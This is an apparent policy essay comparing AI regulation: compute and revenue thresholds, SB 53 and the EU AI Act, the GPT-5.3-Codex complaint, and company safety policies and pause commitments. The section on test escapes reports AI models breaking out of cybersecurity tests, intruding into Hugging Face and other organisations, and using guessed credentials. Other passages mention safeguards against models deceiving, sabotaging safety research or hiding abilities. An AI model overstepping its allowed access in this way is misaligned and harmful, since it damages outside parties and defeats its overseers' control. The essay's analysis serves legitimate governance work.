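If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in a little over 15 months. That is roughly the time between the passage of SB 53 in September 2025 and the disclosure. By December 2026, 10^25 operations could train a model about as capable as 10^26 operations could when California set its threshold. The estimate is uncertain, but a slower rate only delays the problem. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the tenfold fall would take 25 months.

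A fixed line also drifts in the other direction. As chips improve and investment grows, more developers can afford large training runs. The law firm Orrick raised this concern in Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warning that more models could cross California's line and widen the law's scope. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's line by the end of 2028. (If outsiders have overestimated the compute of many models, as they did with Claude, forecasts built on such estimates may be too high.)

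A fixed compute threshold can become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once, so lawmakers have to decide which problem they care about before they change it. If they fear a particular ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to reach that ability. If they fear the unknown abilities of the newest models, it should rise with the largest training runs. Lawmakers could make it rise automatically by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. If that run used 10^27 operations, however, the threshold would be 10^26 again, and most of the year's Claude models would still be below it.

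### Reasoning at run time and distillation

A model's training compute stays the same no matter how much compute is used to run it. Many current models solve hard problems by writing out long chains of reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when it runs. It also cites Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk.

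Adding run-time computation to the total would not fix this, because the total would then mainly measure how widely the model was used. The hypothetical model performs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. A user who had it reason about one problem for ten million tokens would use 4 × 10^18 operations, about one part in 24 million of its training compute. That session would barely change the count, even if it produced a dangerous result. Ordinary use would double the count after 240 trillion tokens of emails and homework.

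Distillation causes a different kind of error. A developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model some of the benefit of the large model's training without repeating it. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on five trillion tokens of such outputs takes 9 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of California's threshold. Distilled models are usually weaker than the originals, but they may still be strong enough to cause harm. New York's 2025 bill had a separate clause for models distilled from frontier models using more than $5 million of computation. At $2 per chip-hour, training the 30-billion-parameter model would cost about $1.25 million, so that clause would not cover it either.

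All of these examples can arise without anyone trying to evade the law, because developers already make models smaller and more efficient to save money. Deliberate efforts to stay under a threshold add to the problem. Compute is still informative at the extremes, since a model trained with 10^21 operations is very unlikely to be at the frontier and one trained with 10^27 probably is. It is less reliable between 10^24 and 10^26, where lawmakers most need it.

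### The dispute over a federal line

Lowering the threshold is the obvious response, and by late 2026 a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 was being publicly disputed. Anthropic had been asking for a federal law for months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the company published its Advanced AI Framework together with an essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a testing regime modelled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration. The same analysis finds that a rival framework from OpenAI contains far more on overriding state laws than on defining thresholds or measuring models.

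Amodei published another essay on 30 November 2026, shortly before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, with five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. He wrote that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...". He thought the right choices could make those risks very small, though never zero. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

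David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected the same day. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, so a law meant for the most advanced systems would reach smaller firms and independent developers. They would find it harder to absorb the costs than established companies, which would gain an advantage.

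Sacks had already made a harsher version of this charge in October 2025, while still at the White House. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that were "damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes how this would work. Anthropic would use fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and freely downloadable models as competitors.

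Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks's objection, undercuts the figure of 100. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used training compute within a factor of ten of the proposed line, and many were much closer. A line of 10^26 would miss those models, which is a better argument for 10^25 than any general appeal to the dangers of AI. It also complicates the accusation of capture, because the lower line would cover more of Anthropic's models, although a large company would still bear the cost more easily than a small one.

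Sacks's argument is stronger on start-ups. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If compliance costs $1 million per model regardless of size, it adds 7% to the cost of that run but only 0.7% to the cost of a run ten times as large. The two sides could settle much of their disagreement by combining a low threshold with light requirements, or by exempting companies with little revenue.

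### Measuring the company

California added a revenue test to its bill's definition of a large developer. A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly described an amendment that set the test at $100 million to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. By September, lawmakers had raised the figure to $500 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed this among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Another change removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation who the law covers, and instead had the technology department make recommendations to the legislature. The state must therefore pass a new statute to correct a badly placed threshold.

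Revenue is even easier to check than compute, because companies' accountants already calculate it, and it is a reasonable guide to who can afford compliance. But it is almost useless for measuring danger. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, so the revenue test can only shrink the group that the compute test selects. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet would have no revenue, and so would be exempt from those duties however much compute it used.

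*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other measures that lawmakers could use, including benchmark scores, the number of users, the number of parameters and what people use a model for. Lawmakers could also use spending on AI research. The following table applies four triggers to invented developers, and the $1 billion figure for research spending is also invented.

| Developer | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 and $500 million revenue | Above $1 billion research spending |
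|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company: $20 billion revenue, $8 billion research, largest model 6 × 10^25 | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| New laboratory: no revenue, $3 billion research, largest model 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Start-up: $20 million revenue, $40 million research, largest model 1.2 × 10^25 | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Small team: $1 million revenue, $3 million research, a distilled model of 9 × 10^23 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

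Research spending does well on the first two rows because it includes the work that makes training more efficient. A company that spends heavily to get the same ability from a tenth of the computation lowers its compute count but not its research budget. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that the computation a company uses for all its experiments may be a better guide to what it can build than the amount used to train any one model. The disadvantage of measuring research spending is that someone has to decide what counts as AI research. A carmaker's work on driver assistance might count, for example, and companies would have reason to dispute such decisions.

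Spending and revenue are facts about a company, so they fit a law that regulates the company as a whole. Such a law could require the developer to assess every model it builds, including small ones and ones that only its staff use. Nobody would need to decide whether a new version of an old model is a separate model, or how to assign the cost of shared training data to particular models. But the developer would have to decide which of its models deserve the most attention, and the regulator would have to judge whether that decision was sensible, so the law would lose some of the clarity of a bright line.

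Company-based triggers also miss the small team in the last row, whose model might be dangerous even though everything about the team is small. Only a direct test of the model's abilities would find it. Such a test comes closest to the risk itself, but developers can run it only after at least part of the training, and somebody would have to test a great many harmless small models to find the exception. The benchmarks wear out quickly, too. A combined scale like that of Ho and colleagues could outlast any single benchmark, but it measures general ability, and a model could have a modest overall score and still be unusually good at, say, finding security flaws. (OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, though as commitments by companies, not as a test of whom a law covers.)

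*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises policymakers to be ready to change both the number they have set and the quantity they measure. The state's government went further in November 2026, when *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* recommended state-set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. A duty on every company would cover distilled or unusually efficient models that fall below a compute threshold. But it would also apply to a firm that adapts a model for dentists, and the state would need some way to distinguish that firm from Anthropic if it wanted to require less of it.

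## AI safety duties that depend on judgment

California and the EU both regulate developers above the threshold mostly through standards and principles, so whether a company has done enough depends on how words such as "reasonable" and "acceptable" are interpreted. In California the company itself largely decides what those words require, while in the EU the company decides initially but a regulator can overrule it.

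### Following your own framework in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a framework with a very high threshold for danger would fit the wording as well as a cautious one. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) noted that the July draft prescribed no particular standards for these plans.

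Standards bodies and assessors have little power under this arrangement. The developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but it need not adopt any particular one. With each new model, it must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply without having used any. The legislature wrote in the law's findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but the findings create no duty.

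The enforceable duty is to comply with what the company itself has written. If a company writes, "We will not release a model that scores above 80 on this test without this safeguard," it has set itself a bright-line rule, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if it breaks that rule. If it writes, "We will apply the safeguards we consider sufficient," there is almost nothing to enforce. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the company to be vague, although customers and journalists may push it to be specific.

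A company that finds its own rule inconvenient can also change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the duty covers.

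### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a dispute over it began the next month, after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that this category required special safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

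OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In a safety report published with the model, it said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The two sides were therefore applying different rules:

- The Midas Project's reading: if cyber capability is high, apply the safeguards.
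- OpenAI's reading: if cyber capability is high and the model has long-range autonomy, apply the safeguards.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI broke its rule when it released the model without the safeguards. OpenAI read the rule as depending on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which nobody can measure well. The company said it had no definitive way to assess this, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, who concluded that the model did not have it. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

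The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint had no official answer at that point. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

A court hearing such a case would first have to decide how much weight to give a company's interpretation of its own framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Doing the same with safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write them clearly. The court might also have to decide whether the explanation in the safety report only interpreted the framework or changed it, because a material change requires a revised framework and a justification. Good faith would not necessarily protect OpenAI, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework.

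The complaint got as far as it did only because OpenAI's framework was fairly specific. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and not to violate the plan or lie about it.

### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties are worded broadly. For example, Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and to do so "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these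 duties. The Commission has since published a template for the reports, which gives developers a more concrete idea of what counts as relevant.

A Code of Practice published in 2025 spells out more of what these duties require. Signing is voluntary. A developer that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not sign has to show the AI Office that it complies in some other adequate way. Much of the Code resembles SB 53. Each signatory writes a safety and security framework, defines the levels of risk it will accept and reports to the AI Office on its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), they have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and introduce new safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable.

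The developer first judges what is acceptable, as in California, but the AI Office may reject that judgment. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. For a company with $500 million in sales, the maximum fine would be $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation.

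| Words that need content | Who supplies it first | Who can disagree |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" | The developer, by choosing its thresholds | The Attorney General can sue over a broken threshold, but probably not over a lax one |
| SB 53: a statement "reasonable under the circumstances" | The developer | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| AI Act: reporting "without undue delay" | The Commission, with help from the Code | EU courts, if the Commission fines someone |
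| Code of Practice: "acceptable" risk | The developer, in its framework | The AI Office, and then EU courts |

Outside assessors contribute evidence in both systems but do not make the final decision in either. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares about a practical weakness in the AI Office's powers. A company threatened with restrictions can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and switched to another. Pandit thought it more important to know which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggested that regulators specify the measures they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the safety problems.

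### When a model escapes from a test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, using information it found online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test.

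These incidents look like the kind of loss of control that developers must assess and reduce under the AI Act. But the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether that exclusion covers a test that goes wrong. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped.

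An unnamed Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could enforce it if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the breach affected some of them. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission had told Soares a month earlier that the duties on systemic risk apply more broadly, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. On that reading, the AI Office could ask how a company isolates its test machines before anything has gone wrong. If the Act applies only after an escape, the Office can punish poor containment but cannot demand improvements beforehand. Scannell's reading would leave even the escape to other laws, such as those against hacking.

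Some of these models may also never have been meant for sale. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach (technical report, quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). The AI Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a model on the market. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* explains that a model used only internally is generally outside the Act's scope if it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect the rights of individuals. The Commission could argue that breaking into a company's systems affects the rights of the people whose data the company holds. OpenAI could answer that the condition concerns what a model is used for, and that nobody deliberately used this one to break into Hugging Face.

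Both positions are serious. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) had already set out four readings of the Act that would cover internal models, along with the objections to them, and paid particular attention to the research exception. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He compared the problem with EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. For AI, regulators would have to decide whether it is enough that a company did not want a model to escape, or whether they should examine what the company did to prevent it.

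The Commission is testing its interpretation on real cases. Soares reports that it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required after an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission's questions to leading developers included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and Stanciuc wrote that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

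The research exclusion was supposed to be one of the Act's clearer lines, separating testing from the market. It proved under-inclusive in a way its drafters had not foreseen, and the Commission now wants to redraw it based on the effect a model had. That may well produce better results in these cases, but developers will find it harder to know in advance when the Act applies to them.

This argument does not arise under SB 53, because its framework duty expressly covers internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. But the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not qualify under that heading.

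### What "robust" leaves a provider to decide

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in healthcare or hiring. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that Article 15 gives no parameters, metrics or threshold for what is acceptable.

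Robustness roughly means that a system keeps working when conditions change. Tamponi and colleagues divide the question into what has to stay stable and which changes the system has to withstand. The first part involves choosing a measure of performance. A filter that selects videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it also blocks many harmless ones. A system that detects shoplifters might instead be set to catch nearly all of them, even if it also raises false alarms. The second part depends on where the system will operate. Deliberate attacks on the input are a serious concern for a self-driving car, but perhaps not for an epidemiologist's forecasting model.

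A hypothetical system for finding tumours in scans detects 95% of them under normal conditions, 91% when the images come from an older scanner and 60% when somebody has subtly altered the images to fool it. The system counts as robust if the provider tests it only on older scanners and tolerates a drop of five percentage points, but not if the provider tolerates only three points or includes deliberate attacks. The provider would also have to decide whether to count missed tumours, false alarms or both. Two honest companies could make these choices differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

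Some of the choices also conflict. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which a common training technique made models more accurate but left some more vulnerable to attack. A provider that maximised accuracy to satisfy one part of Article 15 could therefore do worse on another.

Standards bodies are supposed to reduce this discretion, and a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. But when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, which covers only neural networks and gives little more than an overview of test methods. Further standards are late. They propose general standards for shared terms, more detailed standards for each field, and a regularly updated collection of tests to which providers could contribute. A hospital supplier could then look up which scanner changes to test for,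 and the legislature would not have to list them in a statute.

### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues want lawmakers to begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, while regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its model is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would urgently build their own expertise, and regulators would turn more of the principles into rules as good practices emerged.

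This plan depends on close oversight, because without it companies judge for themselves whether they have followed a principle. California adopted the flexible duty but little of the oversight, and the State Assembly's analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". The EU comes closer to what Schuett and colleagues proposed.

They also accept some rules from the start, such as rules on what information developers must report. In their view, how specific a duty should be depends partly on how well people understand the risk and whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it. They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail. A body that knows the subject and can easily update its text is a good candidate, unless its interests conflict with the aim of the law and nobody can supervise it.

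Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions, which they published in 2024. Events in 2025 and 2026 have supported some of these assumptions more than others.

1. *Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.* The escapes support this. Scannell said that the AI Act "never envisaged" them, and the EU had adopted it only two years earlier. But after similar incidents at three companies, this particular risk is no longer mysterious.
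2. *Many safety practices are still immature.* This is plainly true of measuring autonomy, as OpenAI's reliance on proxy tests shows. It is less true of containment, since engineers were isolating dangerous software from networks long before there were AI agents.
3. *Frontier developers are best placed to improve safety practices.* They have the models and many of the leading researchers. Whether they use that advantage is another matter. Independent experts advising the Commission warned in October 2026 that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, according to the Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny.
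4. *Developers' incentives conflict with the public interest.* OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to go further in August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought that the request might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors. Schuett and colleagues admit that this assumption does not clearly favour principles, because a self-interested company can exploit loopholes in a rule as well as the freedom that a principle gives it.
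5. *Regulators have limited expertise and information.* The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office also found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, and had to ask for more.
6. *Regulators are better at assessing what companies do than at writing detailed rules.* There is little evidence on this yet, because the Commission has not reached a conclusion about either company. For containment the opposite may be true. It is easier to write "test machines must have no connection to the internet" than to judge whether a complicated set of monitored connections is safe.
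7. *Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.* The largest ones evidently can. But uncertainty also costs the regulator, which may have to win an argument about the research exclusion before it can say anything about a company's precautions.

The argument for judgment-based duties depends mainly on the assumption that judging a safety case is easier than drafting a rule, which is in tension with the assumption that regulators know little. An official who does not know enough to specify a good test may not notice that a safety case has left one out. Schuett and colleagues answer that officials can consult independent experts, but this helps only if those experts have access to the models and do not depend on the developers for work.

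### Would precise rules lock in bad practice?

Although these duties leave much open, Schuett and colleagues argue that precise rules written too early could be ineffective or even harmful. One of their sample rules would require developers to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Developers relied on it heavily to make models refuse harmful requests. But their 2024 paper cites research suggesting that it may be more effective to intervene directly on how a model internally represents harmful behaviour. If a 2023 law had required the older method, companies would have had to keep spending money on it and would have had little reason to look for a better one. A careless company could also have defended itself by saying that it had done what the law required.

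American nuclear regulators similarly began with specific requirements, which operators found burdensome and which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles. The officials who wrote the early rules knew more than the industry did, because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators would be in a much weaker position, so the nuclear example, if anything, makes early rules look better than they would be for AI.

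Principles, like rules, can entrench bad practice. SB 53 refers developers to "industry-consensus best practices", and if every company tests its agents on machines that can reach the internet, that is the consensus practice. Nobody will have to defend it in public, whereas a legislature would have to defend a bad rule.

How quickly a rule goes out of date also depends on what it specifies. A required training method can become obsolete within a year. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside system within five days would make sense whatever methods developers used. So would a ban on connecting test machines to the internet without a senior executive's written approval. Regulators can now base such rules on several similar incidents. They have nothing comparable for long-range autonomy, which even the developer that relied on the concept had no definitive way to measure.

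## Capability limits in companies' safety policies

The safety frameworks that California and the EU now require grew out of policies that AI companies wrote voluntarily. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluator METR, twelve companies had such a policy by the end of 2025, and nine of the twelve set capability thresholds.

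These policies are built from if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before going further. X might be the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and Y might be a filter that blocks such requests or better protection against theft of the model. A company that commits in this way chooses the safeguard before it knows how much money a particular model could earn, and its harmless models need no extra safeguards. The commitment is worded as a bright-line rule, but it works as one only if somebody can tell whether the model can do X.

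### Help with biological weapons

The METR comparison quotes the thresholds that three companies had set for biological weapons by December 2025.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help counts | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | None |
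| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

None of these limits can be applied by measurement alone. Suppose a company recruits 40 science graduates and asks them to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Five of the 20 who work without the model succeed, compared with nine of the 20 who work with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +49, so the model may not help or may nearly triple the success rate. With 160 people and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 5 to 35 points. Someone would still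 have to decide whether the gain is "significant" and whether the procedure was one of the hard steps.

Anthropic ran into this problem with real models. In the post that introduced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this uncertainty about the risk a "zone of ambiguity".

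A company could avoid ambiguity by tying a safeguard to a benchmark score. xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft, in its policy, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. A score is easy to check, but a model's ability to answer written questions about pathogens doesn't show whether it can coach a novice through the laboratory work.

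When no test can settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the policy's effect depends on what the company does when it is unsure. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which includes filters on what users ask and what the model answers. It describes its approach in such cases as precautionary, meaning that it applies the safeguards without knowing that a model has crossed the threshold. That was a sensible way to handle doubt, and Anthropic reports that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, but precaution costs a company much more when the safeguard is to stop training.

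### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that the pause covered both development and deployment. Anthropic specified the second and third levels of safeguards in detail and left the fourth and later levels largely undefined. It expected some of the later safeguards to be beyond the ability of any single company, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards.

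The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a "binary trigger" with more flexible responses. The new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. For ordinary biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that small groups of users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, but it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

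Anthropic gave three reasons. First, ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act when a model approached a threshold. Second, governments had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Third, the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, RAND, a research institute, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The underlying argument is that if one careful developer pauses and the rest do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models. According to Firstpost, Anthropic gave Business Insider similar reasons, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

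Many outsiders saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything, and that many now expected Anthropic to make some effort but do nothing that would interfere much with its business. Outsiders also asked why any other company should commit itself if Anthropic could not.

Calling the commitment "broken" is slightly unfair, because Anthropic changed the policy openly and says it did so before reaching the higher levels. The situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had not arisen either. But the timing also supports the critics, because a commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened. The competitive pressure was no surprise, since the company had foreseen in 2023 that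 it could not manage the later safeguards alone. The old policy's achievements were at the lower level. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had firmer written commitments than Anthropic has now. When METR compared their policies, both had conditions for halting deployment and development. Under OpenAI's policy, the company will not deploy a model with "high" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a model with "critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient. According to Semafor, the head of Google DeepMind shares Anthropic's doubts that one company can slow down by itself.

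In November 2026, Anthropic did slow down on its own. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describe a delay in releasing models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the company postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model. The delay could last longer if Anthropic was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, so its length depends on the company's own judgment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A short pause evidently need not hurt a company financially, but six weeks is weak evidence about the effects of a long one.

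### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

If a company cannot risk pausing while its competitors continue, they could all accept the same limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed basing such limits partly on pretraining loss.

Before each token of a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so lower is better. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a limit on one is a limit on the other.)

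*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal, under which developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", such as a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not say where the limit should be, but expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI may be close to that range, since its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased one has reached 0.732. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, the unreleased model's successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

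Loss has advantages as a limit. It summarises many abilities in one number and does not become less useful over time, as benchmarks do. Developers can measure it before the later reinforcement learning stage, and it may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

### Same loss, different capability

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The figures below pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks using Ho and colleagues' method. 机器之心 took the figures from Kaplan's post.

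| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

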